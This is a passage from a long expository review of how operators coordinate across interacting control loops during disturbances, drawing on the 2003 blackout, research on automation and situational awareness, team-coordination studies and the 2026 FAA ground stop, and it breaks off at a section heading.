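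Seeing the whole sequence in a table makes the diagnosis look easier than it was. *Behind Human Error* warns that knowing the outcome biases judgements about how people reached their decisions. The callers reported fragments, and the operators were also doing their normal work. But they had nearly an hour between the first loss of a line to a tree and the final cascade, compared with seconds in Spain. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that people could have prevented the blackout. Deliberately disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 might have been enough.

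The alarm failure was one of several causes. btw.media argues that blaming one defective application hides a longer chain of planning, maintenance and coordination failures, and notes that the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: inadequate understanding of the system, situational awareness, tree trimming, and diagnostic support from the reliability coordinator. Working alarms would have alerted the operators to the first line loss in time to prepare for the second, but would not have prevented the lines from touching trees.

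The case therefore only partly supports the claim about coordination. The people responsible for different parts of the grid needed each other's information, and some of them exchanged it. The exchange failed because the people at the centre of it trusted an instrument that no longer worked, and nobody else knew enough to challenge it.

### How routine interruptions pile up

In these cases, operators faced something they did not understand. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, ask whether a team can also collapse under problems it knows how to solve. They start with the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A bomb attack had closed the airport where both were due to land. The KLM crew then had to cope with duty-hour limits, a runway that was narrow for such large aircraft, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. None of these was especially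 strange by itself, but Rudolph and Repenning, following the organisational theorist Karl Weick, think the combination wore down the crew's ability to communicate and notice warning signs, until the captain began his take-off without clearance.

In their model, interruptions arrive, wait in a stock of unresolved ones, and leave when somebody deals with them correctly. A mistake leaves the interruption in the stock. The unit is a mental step, so a difficult problem counts for more than an easy one. Stress depends on how fast the team would have to work to clear the stock in the time it wants to take:

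stress = (interruptions pending ÷ desired resolution time) ÷ normal resolution rate

If a crew that normally completes 10 steps a minute wants to clear 20 pending steps within a minute, its stress is 2. Moderate stress makes people work faster, but too much makes them slower and more prone to error. The Yerkes–Dodson law describes this inverted-U relationship between stress and performance.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a team with *B* pending interruptions resolves *B*(20 − *B*)/20 of them per minute, and 3.75 new ones arrive each minute.

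| Pending | Resolved per minute | What happens to the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 | stays at 5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | shrinks |
| 14 | 4.2 | shrinks |
| 15 | 3.75 | balances, but any change tips it |
| 16 | 3.2 | grows |
| 18 | 1.8 | grows faster |

The tipping point is a backlog of 15. A burst of work that raises the backlog to 14 does no lasting harm, though the team takes almost nine minutes to get it back down to 6. If a burst raises it to 16, the team comes to a complete standstill in less than three minutes, even without another burst.

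The normal workload determines how close the team is to the tipping point. If arrivals rise by 28%, from 3.75 to 4.8 a minute, the backlog settles at 8 and the tipping point drops to 12. The margin shrinks from ten interruptions to four, although the team is still keeping up and may feel it is coping well.

Rudolph and Repenning's simulations behave in the same way. The team recovered when they doubled the arrival rate for one minute, but collapsed and did not recover when they raised it by 120% for the same time. This resembles a metastable failure in computing, where an overload outlasts its trigger, except that the overload persists because people are tired rather than because a server is busy with retries.

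Irregular arrivals are dangerous too. At the same average rate, a simulated team survived when the standard deviation of arrivals was 10% of the mean, but collapsed after about an hour when it was 20%. Rudolph and Repenning ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation and found that survival time fell steeply as variation increased. Even at the lowest level, survival time ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes (more than ten days), so a long record of coping is weak evidence that a team is safe.

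If the model is right, coordination can overload a team as well as save it. A phone call from a neighbouring control room is an interruption that may take several mental steps to answer. Extra staff increase the team's capacity less than proportionally, because people have to coordinate with each other. Stopping to rethink the situation also lets the backlog grow. Rudolph and Repenning therefore recommend fixed rules for such moments, like the turnaround time that Everest climbers set in advance and should obey even if the summit looks close.

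Removing work can help more than reorganising it. One night, five aircraft were waiting to land on an aircraft carrier, three of them with mechanical trouble. The ship's crew eventually sent the one in the worst condition to an airfield on land. It ran out of fuel on the way and its aircrew ejected, at a cost of at least $38 million. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that the diversion may have saved the other aircraft by bringing the ship's crew back below its tipping point. Weick and a colleague had earlier presented the case as a failure of communication.

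Fixed rules work less well when the problem is new. In *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator, Paries and Somvang (2017) report that the more people train to follow set patterns in anticipated situations, the more an unexpected one may unsettle them. Cascades usually combine many familiar alarms with an unfamiliar cause. Rudolph and Repenning mention trainee doctors in simulated emergencies who had to think aloud and ask for help listing four or five symptoms and hypotheses. In preliminary observations, this often pointed them to a better solution in less than two minutes, but control room operators can use the method only if they have that much time.

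The model makes the strong assumptions that the team already knows a suitable response to every interruption, must deal with all of them to survive, and discovers its errors immediately. It also omits the main task that the interruptions disturb, and treats individuals, groups and organisations alike. Alarm floods fit the model only partly, since operators can safely ignore many alarms that repeat the same information.

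The model's most important assumption, the inverted U, is disputed. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson derived it in 1908 from experiments that gave mice electric shocks, and critics question whether the result applies to the many situations in which psychologists have since used it. Rudolph and Repenning answer that studies of urgent tasks tend to support the curve, while those that contradict it often concern strain over weeks or months. The model needs only the downward half of the curve to produce the collapse, so it does not depend on moderate stress improving anyone's work.

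The simulations show what follows from these assumptions, but they cannot show that real teams behave this way. Rudolph and Repenning built the model from published accounts of disasters, including Tenerife, so its resemblance to those disasters is not an independent test. Others could check its prediction that, before a collapse, the backlog keeps rising while people resolve problems faster at first and then more slowly. Alarm logs that record when each alarm arrived and when the operator acknowledged it could show this pattern, but only roughly, because acknowledging an alarm takes one click and resolving it may take half an hour.

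## What operators need to know about several loops at once

In Ohio in 2003, the operators could read their screens but did not know that the alarm list had stopped updating. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would say that the operators lacked situational awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most researchers start from, divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what is likely to happen next. For example, a driver perceives brake lights ahead, understands that the traffic is stopping, and projects that the lorry behind may not stop in time.

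Endsley's definition fits almost any task, so it leaves open which facts an operator should be aware of.

### Six things to know about each loop

For a single loop, an operator can do quite well with the reading, the setpoint and the position of the actuator. When loops interact, the accidents and blackouts described so far suggest that she needs to know six things about each loop:

- *Goal:* which quantity it controls, and the setpoint.
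- *Mode:* how it is working at the moment, for example in automatic, in manual, or stuck at the end of its range.
- *Authority:* who or what can change it, stop it or overrule it. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had orders from both a controller and TCAS, and the rules on which to obey were ambiguous.
- *Margin:* how far the quantity is from the limit where equipment disconnects, and how much further the actuator can go.
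- *Speed:* how soon it reacts, and how soon the reaction takes effect.
- *Side effects:* what its actions do to the quantities that other loops control, as when Spain's damping measures raised the voltage.

Operators can find it hard to work out a loop's mode. In a second simulator experiment by Woltjer and colleagues, ten crews flew an Airbus A330 whose autothrust was damaged by a lightning strike in a way that no manual described. The autothrust still worked in modes that hold the thrust constant, such as an open climb, where the aircraft's pitch controls the speed. In the mode where thrust controls the speed, it disconnected or would not engage. A pilot who tried it during an open climb could reasonably conclude that it was working normally. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys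 the automation's state and behaviour, including when the automation performs as designed but an accident still follows.

Suppose a town draws 400 cubic metres of water an hour from a hilltop tank. Pumps fill the tank from a basin at the treatment works, and filters fill the basin. Then a water main bursts and demand jumps to 600 cubic metres an hour. One filter is out of service for cleaning, so the others can supply at most 450.

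| | Tank loop | Basin loop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | keep the tank 4 m deep by adjusting the pumps | keep the basin 3 m deep by adjusting the filters |
| Mode | automatic | automatic, but at its maximum |
| Authority | network operator; a low-level trip can stop the pumps | supervisor at the treatment works |
| Margin | 2 m (400 cubic metres) before taps run dry | 2 m (200 cubic metres) before the pumps trip; no spare filter capacity |
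| Speed | seconds | a few minutes |
| Side effects | pumping faster drains the basin | a low basin stops the pumps |

The tank loop runs the pumps at 600 cubic metres an hour, which keeps the tank at exactly 4 metres. The basin loses 150 cubic metres an hour, or 1.5 metres of depth. After 80 minutes the basin is down to 1 metre and the pumps trip. If nobody restarts them, the town drains the tank's usable water in another 40 minutes, two hours after the burst.

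The network operator could give repair crews nearly four hours to isolate the burst instead of two. To do this, she would let the pumps run for 72 minutes, until the basin was 1.2 metres deep, and then limit them to 450 cubic metres an hour. The basin would then stay level, and the tank would last another 2 hours 40 minutes.

But for the first 80 minutes, her own loop gives her no reason to act, because the tank is at its setpoint and the pumps are working. After 32 minutes the basin is 2.2 metres deep, which she can perceive if she has a display of it. To understand it, she has to connect the level with the pumps and the filters' maximum; otherwise she would expect the basin to recover. To project the time left before the trip, she divides the 1.2 metres above the trip level by 1.5 metres an hour and gets 48 minutes. If she didn't know about the trip, she would count on the whole 2.2 metres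 and expect 88 minutes.

### How researchers measure awareness

Endsley's own method is to freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask the operator questions such as how deep the basin is, whether it is rising or falling, and when the pumps will trip. Researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's record. A big advantage of this method is that it measures awareness before anyone knows how the incident will end. But it depends on memory, so an operator who never memorises the basin level because she can find it in two seconds would score badly, although her habit may serve her perfectly well.

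Real-time probes avoid this by leaving the displays on. The researcher asks a question while the operator works and times the answer, on the theory that a well-informed operator knows the answer or where to look for it. But a slow answer could also mean that the operator was busy. The question can also help the operator, since someone who hears "How deep is the basin?" will probably start watching the basin.

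A third approach is to infer awareness from behaviour, for example by planting a false reading and seeing whether anyone notices. This doesn't interrupt the work, but people's actions don't always show what they know. An operator who slows the pumps only to save electricity would seem to have foreseen the trip. Another might see the falling level, decide that something else is more urgent, and seem to have missed it.

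With any of these methods, researchers learn only about the facts they thought to test. Questions based on one operator's displays would probably cover her own loop thoroughly but leave out its side effects on other operators' loops.

### One person or several

Nobody in a large control room can follow every value in all six categories. Researchers disagree about whether somebody has to.

According to Endsley, a team has good awareness when each member has the awareness their job requires, and members whose jobs overlap agree on the facts they both need. Eduardo Salas, a psychologist who studies teams, puts more weight on the processes between people, such as passing on information and checking assumptions. A team of well-informed people can have poor awareness if its members don't talk to each other.

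Neville Stanton and his colleagues treat awareness as distributed across a whole system of people, displays and documents. The people need different but compatible pictures of the situation, rather than the same one, and a way to pass information to whoever needs it.

The distributed account fits the waterworks well. The network operator needs to know only the basin's depth, the trip level and the filters' maximum from the supervisor, and he needs to know how fast she is pumping. If each gets this information in time, neither has to understand the other's job.

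This arrangement broke down in the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the alarm servers had failed but the operators did not. Stanton could call this a failed exchange and Endsley a gap in the operators' own awareness, but both would probably recommend telling operators when alarm servers fail.

It is often enough for the right person to know each part of the system, provided somebody also knows which parts affect each other. Side effects are the most likely to be nobody's responsibility. For example, the supervisor looks after the basin and the network operator looks after the tank, but neither job includes knowing that a low basin stops the pumps. One person who roughly knows these links may be more useful than several who each know a single loop very well.

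Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, wants research on automation failure to take this wider view. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, she places failures within a system of several people and several machine components, rather than one person and one machine.

### People kept out of the loop

Automation can weaken awareness even of a single loop. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task. Participants used an expert system that gave them anything from no help to full automation, and then the system failed. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide what to do, and this slowness was associated with lower awareness. They could still report the basic facts but understood them less well. These effects were smaller for participants who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris attributed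 the effect mainly to a shift from active to passive thinking, since people who only watch decisions have less reason to work out what the facts mean.

Later experiments gave mixed results, and in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two others combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation. A task's stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and the degree rises when a machine does more of the task or takes over a later stage. They then compared this ranking with the ranking by score using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no pattern.

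| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

Wickens had named this trade-off the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain the name in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is short for degree of automation).

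The benefit in normal operation is well supported, but the evidence for the drawbacks is weaker. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. A two-sided test would double the *p*-values, putting those for both the loss of awareness and the poorer performance after a failure above the usual 0.05 threshold. Tau also measures only order, so it can't show whether people were one second slower or thirty. Results varied widely between experiments. For awareness, Endsley and Kiris's experiment had a tau of −0.84, four experiments found no effect, and two found better awareness with more automation.

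The most practical finding comes from six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, which suggests that a system that points out the falling basin is safer than one that also decides what the pumps should do. But according to the figures for individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so a designer should treat this as no more than a promising idea.

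### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most participants in those experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results applied to experienced operators of complicated plants. Their paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test with eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised procedure system, with four degrees of automation from manual upwards, helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief system. During the tests, a valve failed to close.

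Awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after the failure did not appear.

Wickens and his colleagues replied with five objections. They said the study tested the wrong kind of failure, because the valve that failed was part of the plant and the procedure system kept working. The awareness measure asked crews how important various readings were, instead of what the readings had been. Crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, but the study gave this little weight. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures.

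The objection about awareness is strong, because the network operator at the waterworks may know that the basin's depth matters without knowing that it has dropped to 2.2 metres. The crews also gave their ratings after each scenario had ended, when they had probably worked out what was wrong. Failing to find an effect with only eight crews is also weak evidence that there isn't one.

The objection about the valve is less persuasive for cascades. In Spain, Virginia and the waterworks, much of the automation worked as designed while something else went wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning's scenario was closer to these cases than an experiment in which a decision aid suddenly stops. They studied a useful question but measured the answer poorly. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the matter is still open.

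Jamieson and Skraaning argue, in reply to another critic, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't predict control room performance by scaling up results from simple tasks. If that is right, the same reasoning limits what Jamieson and Skraaning can conclude about a power grid or an airline from their own simulator.

Other studies of realistic work also give a more favourable picture of automation. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied railway signalling and found that people reported less workload with more automation, in both normal and disrupted phases. Performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. However, the disruptions were to traffic, so these findings may not apply when the automation itself fails.

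Making the automation's activity visible may also help. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it did when the automation controlled individual components. They did not find the same benefit in their third experiment, where the automation carried out steps of a procedure. A clear display of each loop's mode has some experimental support because it shows the automation of individual components, but a display explaining an automated agent's plan has less.

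### What counts as a failure

Jamieson and Skraaning later concluded that part of the dispute came from how "failure" was defined. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that overly narrow or broad definitions make it unclear what a model of human performance can explain. Under the narrow definition, automation fails when it suddenly stops or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason, but real accidents often don't fit that description neatly.

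One example is Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was already at ground level, so the autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as it should for a landing. The autopilot, which used a different altimeter, raised the nose to stay on the approach path. Both loops followed their rules, but together they slowed the aircraft until it stalled, and the crew noticed too late.

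Skraaning and Jamieson call failures of this kind systemic. The category also includes automatic systems that work in contradictory ways, which is very close to harmful loop interaction. Systemic failures are rare in experiments. When Kanaan and Donmez applied the categories to published experiments on automated vehicles, they found only two that used systemic failures. Most of the experiments presented the driver with a hidden or unexpected mode, often in similar scenarios where the driver had to take over.

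### Making sense of a surprise

The crew of Flight 1951 had the wrong explanation for what the aircraft was doing. Psychologists who study sensemaking, or how people work out what is going on, call an explanation of a situation a frame. People use it to decide which facts to look for and what those facts mean. A surprise is a fact that doesn't fit the frame, and reframing means finding an explanation that fits that fact.

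Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, interviewed 20 airline pilots and collected 48 cases of surprise. The pilots had trouble spotting subtle cues, working out what the automation was doing, and choosing an action while they had other tasks to do. People under such pressure often explain away an odd reading to preserve their current understanding of the situation. The cases come from volunteers' memories, and 14 of the 20 pilots were instructors or examiners, so the interviews are better for learning what makes it hard to revise that understanding than for estimating how often pilots fail to do so.

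Interacting loops make reframing harder because a compensating loop can hide the surprising fact, as in the distillation column. At the waterworks, the operator's frame, "a main has burst in the town", is correct, and the steady tank is consistent with it. But the frame is incomplete, and she could learn this only from a reading in somebody else's part of the plant.

Interacting loops can also make readings come and go. In the 2025 Amazon outage, for example, health checks alternated between failing and healthy. In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Clewley and Nixon (2021) tested how well 65 airline pilots recognised intermittent signals. The pilots saw a short animation of a cockpit warning and had 15 seconds to pick it from six options. They knew one warning, for low pressure in the de-icing system, from everyday flying, while the other, about the aircraft's attitude reference, was rare.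 Each warning appeared either continuously for two seconds or as two separate one-second flashes.

| Warning | Correct when continuous | Correct when intermittent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 98% |
| Rare | 65% | 42% |

The pilots were also slower, averaging 7 seconds for the familiar, continuous warning and more than 11 for the rare, intermittent one. The experiment used only one warning of each type, on a web page, so some of the gap may come from the particular warnings. Real incidents can involve many more signals. Clewley and Nixon count about thirty changes in the cockpit indications during the first 99 seconds of the emergency on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

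Paries and Somvang's warning about training to set patterns has some experimental support. Rankin and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots dealt quickly with abnormal events in a familiar training scenario but struggled with similar events in a different context. They also point out that no pilot could completely understand a modern airliner. People mostly rely on local explanations that they put together as needed. This suggests that operators should be able to quickly look up the relevant items on the list of six, and shouldn't have to remember them all.

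### Does "loss of situational awareness" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel think situational awareness is a less scientific concept than it looks. In a 2004 article, they called it a folk model, a familiar phrase that seems to explain behaviour but only renames it. For example, an investigator might conclude that the network operator missed the falling basin because she had lost situational awareness. If his only evidence that she had lost it is that she missed the basin, his explanation is circular, and no evidence could prove it wrong.

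Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator who knows that the pumps tripped can describe as a loss of awareness anything the operator did not know at the time. Rankin and her colleagues add that "lost" implies inattention, when the operator may have been paying close attention to the facts that seemed relevant within her frame.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens answered in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept. Researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, and the two don't always match. An operator may know exactly what is happening and still choose badly, or know very little and still avoid a bad outcome. The concept also leads to practical advice. An overloaded operator needs fewer tasks, but one who has time to spare and still misses the basin needs a better display.

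Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different uses of the term. If researchers freeze a simulation before the pumps trip and find that operators who know the basin's depth later save the town's water more often, awareness helps explain the result. An accident report usually has no such measurement, so it would be more useful to record that the basin's depth was on a screen in another building and that nobody had told the network operator about the trip.

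### The missing experiment

Hardly any of the research on awareness tests the claim that someone who understands one loop well can make the whole system worse. The experiments in the meta-analysis compared degrees of automation. The nuclear crews had a single procedure system, and Clewley and Nixon's pilots saw one warning at a time. The airline crews in the simulator faced several connected problems, but the researchers did not vary how much the crews knew about the connections.

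The research supports the narrower conclusion that people who only watch automation may understand less of what it is doing, at least in simple tasks, and that they find unfamiliar, unstable signals hard to recognise. Both problems probably matter more when a disturbance starts in a loop that somebody else runs. The claim that operators need to know about side effects still rests on accident investigations and calculations like the waterworks example.

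Testing this directly would not be especially hard. Researchers could give every crew the same simulated plant and the same training on one loop, but show only half of them how that loop affects its neighbours. They could pause the simulation before any equipment trips, ask the crews about the neighbouring loops, then resume and see which crews keep the plant running. Some crews should get an equal amount of extra information about their own loop. Otherwise, better results might only show that more information helps.

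## How people coordinate across loops during a disturbance

At the waterworks, the network operator and the treatment supervisor together had the information needed to give the repair crews nearly four hours instead of two. Such information helps only if it reaches the right person in time and both people then follow the same plan. Researchers have described these requirements fairly well but measured them much less often.

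### The working parts

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that people working together know they share. Suppose the supervisor lists the filter that is out for cleaning on the morning's maintenance sheet and assumes that the network operator has read it. She hasn't, so she doesn't know to ask about the filter, and her silence makes the supervisor more confident that she knows.

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions under pressure, described this trap in 2005 with Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods. Their chapter, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, is about work in which people pursue a goal together and each person's actions depend on the others'. They think such work requires a mostly unspoken agreement that each person will keep pursuing the shared goal and will tell the others when they no longer can.

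Klein and his colleagues also want people to be predictable to each other. The network operator is predictable if she tells the supervisor that she will cut the pumps to 450 cubic metres an hour once the basin is 1.2 metres deep. He can then plan for the cut instead of wondering why the water level has stopped falling.

The pump operator also has to be directable, meaning that the filter operator can get her to change course when conditions change. If another filter clogs and the filters' output drops from 450 to 400 cubic metres an hour while she keeps pumping 450, the basin loses 50 cubic metres an hour and the pumps trip in 24 minutes. He has to reach her within that time, and she has to accept his word that 450 is now too much.

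Someone also needs the authority to decide which losses to accept. If the crews can't find the burst, it may be best to cut off some districts so that the hospital keeps its water, but perhaps neither the operator nor the supervisor is allowed to order that. As at Überlingen, the question of who has the final say is much easier to settle before an emergency than during one.

Handovers are a weak point because an unusual setting can outlast the shift of the person who knows the reason for it. An operator who arrives to find the tank falling and the pumps running below demand could easily take this for a mistake. If she raises the pumps to 600 while the basin is at 1.2 metres, they will trip eight minutes later. A note that reads "pumps at 450" wouldn't stop her, but one that also gives the reason, and what would justify a change, probably would.

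None of this catches a side effect that neither operator knows about. One remedy is to have someone who operates no controls ask, before each change, which other loop will respond, in which direction and how fast. This person needs only a rough map of how the loops affect each other, but must have enough authority to delay a change, or busy colleagues will ignore the question. The argument for this role rests mostly on cases where nobody had it, such as the 2024 loss of load in Virginia.

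### The shuttle leak as an example

When a hydraulic leak appeared during a space shuttle launch, shared audio channels let mission controllers responsible for other systems work out what the leak meant for their own equipment before anyone called them. They also overheard the new plan as it went to the astronauts.

The plan to shut down the auxiliary power units in a different order required the controllers to share an estimate of how bad the leak was, the flight director to weigh what they would learn against the safety of the units, and the astronauts to know that the unfamiliar order was deliberate.

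The later meetings between the controllers and the engineers who had designed the units took much longer. Woods and Patterson say these meetings gave people a chance to correct errors in the assessment, align the two groups' expectations, and look for further side effects of changing the plan. Some questions that had seemed settled came up again. Mission control also had specialists on call, who studied the mission before anything went wrong so that they could join the response to an incident more effectively.

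This is one case, and in some ways an easy one, because much of the discussion could wait until the shuttle was in orbit. It shows how the parts fit together, but the mission might have gone just as well with clumsier coordination.

### What coordination costs

Coordinating during a disturbance takes time from the people who have the least to spare. Laura Maguire's *Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination* (ACM Queue, 2019) examines this problem in software incidents. To bring in an expert, someone has to work out who is needed, reach that person and explain what has happened so far. The engineer doing the repair can usually explain it best. Managers and customer support staff also want updates, which someone has to stop and write.

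Suppose three engineers join an incident at different times, and each needs a ten-minute briefing from the person doing the repair. She loses half an hour if she briefs them one at a time. A single joint briefing would take ten minutes, but the early arrivals would have to wait for it. Giving a three-minute update every quarter of an hour would take another fifth of her time.

The number of pairs who might need to talk also grows faster than the group, from six pairs among four people to 66 among twelve. A shared channel replaces separate calls with one message, which is why it worked well in mission control, but everyone has to listen to things that don't concern them. The mission controllers could follow the shared channels because they had practised with them and knew what to listen for.

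Many software companies put an incident commander in charge to keep the conversation orderly. Maguire warns that the commander can become a bottleneck if every question has to go through them. Responders may then start talking privately, which gets the work done faster but leaves others with an outdated understanding of the incident. She advises organisations to find out which competing demands led people to talk privately before forbidding it.

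Her account is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how many minutes a commander saves or wastes. It suggests comparing the length of a conversation with the time budget, which is the time between the first detectable sign and the point after which an action no longer helps. An operator has time for a ten-minute briefing if the basin has 80 minutes left, but with only eight minutes left, the operator should cut the pumps and explain afterwards.

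### Experiments that disturb teams

Some researchers deliberately disturb teams and measure how their communication changes. Many use Shannon entropy, which measures how varied a series of events is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of events of type *i*. If a team makes 20 remarks, 16 instructions and 4 acknowledgements, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the remarks are split equally among five types, it is 2.32 bits. Low entropy suggests the team is following a regular pattern, and a peak suggests it is changing how it works.

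David, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training*, applied this to nine teams of four students at the University of Twente. The students were learning to resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest, using a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. One led the team, one gave drugs, and two handled chest compressions and breathing. The researchers studied one session before the eight-week course and one at the end. They sorted everything the teams said into 28 types and calculated the entropy over a moving window of 26 remarks for the first session and 21 for the second. Instructors rated each team's performance.

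The better teams switched more often between orderly and disorderly periods but spent more of their time in orderly ones. During disorderly periods, they combined standard behaviour with speaking up and checking on each other, while weaker teams showed less initiative. This suggests a good team can drop a routine that no longer works and soon settle into another.

The study covered only nine teams, and David and colleagues advise caution about part of their statistical analysis. Ten instructions that are each acknowledged in turn have the same entropy as ten instructions in a row followed by ten acknowledgements, although only the first pattern looks like a working conversation. The researchers also classified any shorter-than-average period as disorderly, whatever its entropy, so a brief but tidy exchange would count as disorder. Finally, the instructors may have given good marks partly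 because they liked how a team communicated, which alone would produce a link between communication and performance.

All four students were also in one room with one patient. Cooke describes a simulation closer to the problem of separate loops. Its participants played mission control, a laboratory directing a Mars rover, two astronauts at a space station, and a lunar colony with an untrustworthy robot. They spoke over radios with built-in delays. At set times, an asteroid hit the Moon or an astronaut came loose during a spacewalk. The researchers tracked who was talking to whom, where the vehicles were, and the heart rates of two participants. They treated each of these as a layer of the system and looked for sudden changes in its entropy, an approach called layered dynamics, to see which parts of the system a disturbance had reached and when.

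This study is useful mainly as a demonstration of the method. Participants followed scripts for their actions and messages, so some of the reorganisation may have come from the scripts. Cooke gives no sample size and doesn't report whether teams that reorganised faster performed better.

She also describes an experiment by Mustafa Demir and colleagues (2021), in which three-member teams photographed targets with a simulated drone. One member was secretly a researcher pretending to be an AI system. When a display failed, the other two usually adapted by telling each other what it would have shown. When the supposed AI misunderstood them, they could get through only by repeating the request, and many teams gave up and missed the photograph. Some participants blamed themselves because they assumed the AI knew the task better than they did.

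The false AI was neither predictable nor directable, in Klein and his colleagues' terms. The display failure was easier to handle because each person knew what the other needed. Practice with disruptions may also help. In earlier research by Jamie Gorman and colleagues, cited by David and colleagues, teams that had trained with unexpected disruptions coped better with new conditions than teams trained to follow a fixed procedure.

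### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

Coordination is even harder when people belong to different organisations. On 13 November 2026, during a wave of unrelated computer outages, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. The findings are preliminary, and the companies involved disagree about the cause.

L3Harris, a defence contractor, owns and maintains the network that carries radio and radar signals to the FAA's control centres. It was replacing copper lines with optical fibre and installing new routers, the devices that direct data through a network. FAA head Bryan Bedford described the failure to a congressional subcommittee on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*:

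1. On 21 October, a technician tried to install a router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He did not succeed and suspended the work.
2. He came back on 13 November, not knowing that the main fibre line had a fault. The fault made the connection unstable, so the router could not configure itself properly.
3. He forced the installation through.
4. This set off a cascade on the backup copper line, which flooded the network with signals.

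The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than the network's older equipment could handle. A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, was another possible source of the flood. L3Harris had replaced the router there three weeks earlier, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026), and the work in El Dorado appears to have triggered the trouble in Amarillo.

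Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the trouble sometimes affected both the primary and the backup lines (Los Angeles Times, *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground*, 2026). Shorrock and Straeter had warned controllers to expect backups to fail eventually in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (2004), a report for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

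#### Stopping departures

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA ordered the ground stop. WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* puts the order at 3:54 pm Eastern time, while CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* puts it at 3:36 pm. Controllers and pilots brought the flights down safely using the radios and radar feeds that still worked, according to Military + Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Medical, police and military flights could continue.

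Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy explained the ground stop in the Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026), saying the FAA would not tolerate the risk of controllers being unable to immediately talk to aircraft and see where they were. The stop did not repair the network, but officials could order it without knowing what was wrong. An aircraft at a gate can wait for hours, while one in the air has limited fuel and needs a controller. With no new departures, each landing reduced the work that depended on the failing equipment.

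#### Finding the source

The repair took longer because L3Harris could not tell where the flood was coming from. Its network operations centre in Florida took several hours to find out, according to an unnamed person quoted in CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage*. An FAA employee eventually helped trace the flood to El Dorado, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris then blocked both sites, which stabilised the network. As a precaution, technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. The FAA allowed departures again at 8:15 pm.

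The people involved each had different information about the problem. The technician knew that he had just forced a new router into service, the operations centre was responsible for spotting trouble on the network, and controllers knew that their radios and radar were cutting out. A list of work in progress would have been a good place to start looking for the cause, since a change made shortly before a failure is an obvious possibility.

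Other communication went better. Bedford called airline executives within about half an hour and held several more calls that evening, according to Boston 25 News' *DOT Secretary Sean Duffy keeps blaming L3Harris after FAA ground stop*. Chris Sununu, who heads the airlines' trade group, praised him for it. This division of labour was sensible because the airlines got their news from somebody who wasn't tracing the fault. Within minutes of the stop, about ten federal agencies were in contact with each other, and the White House led a joint call. Officials later delayed a press conference by more than half an hour to avoid interrupting the final stage of the repair.

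#### Who was responsible

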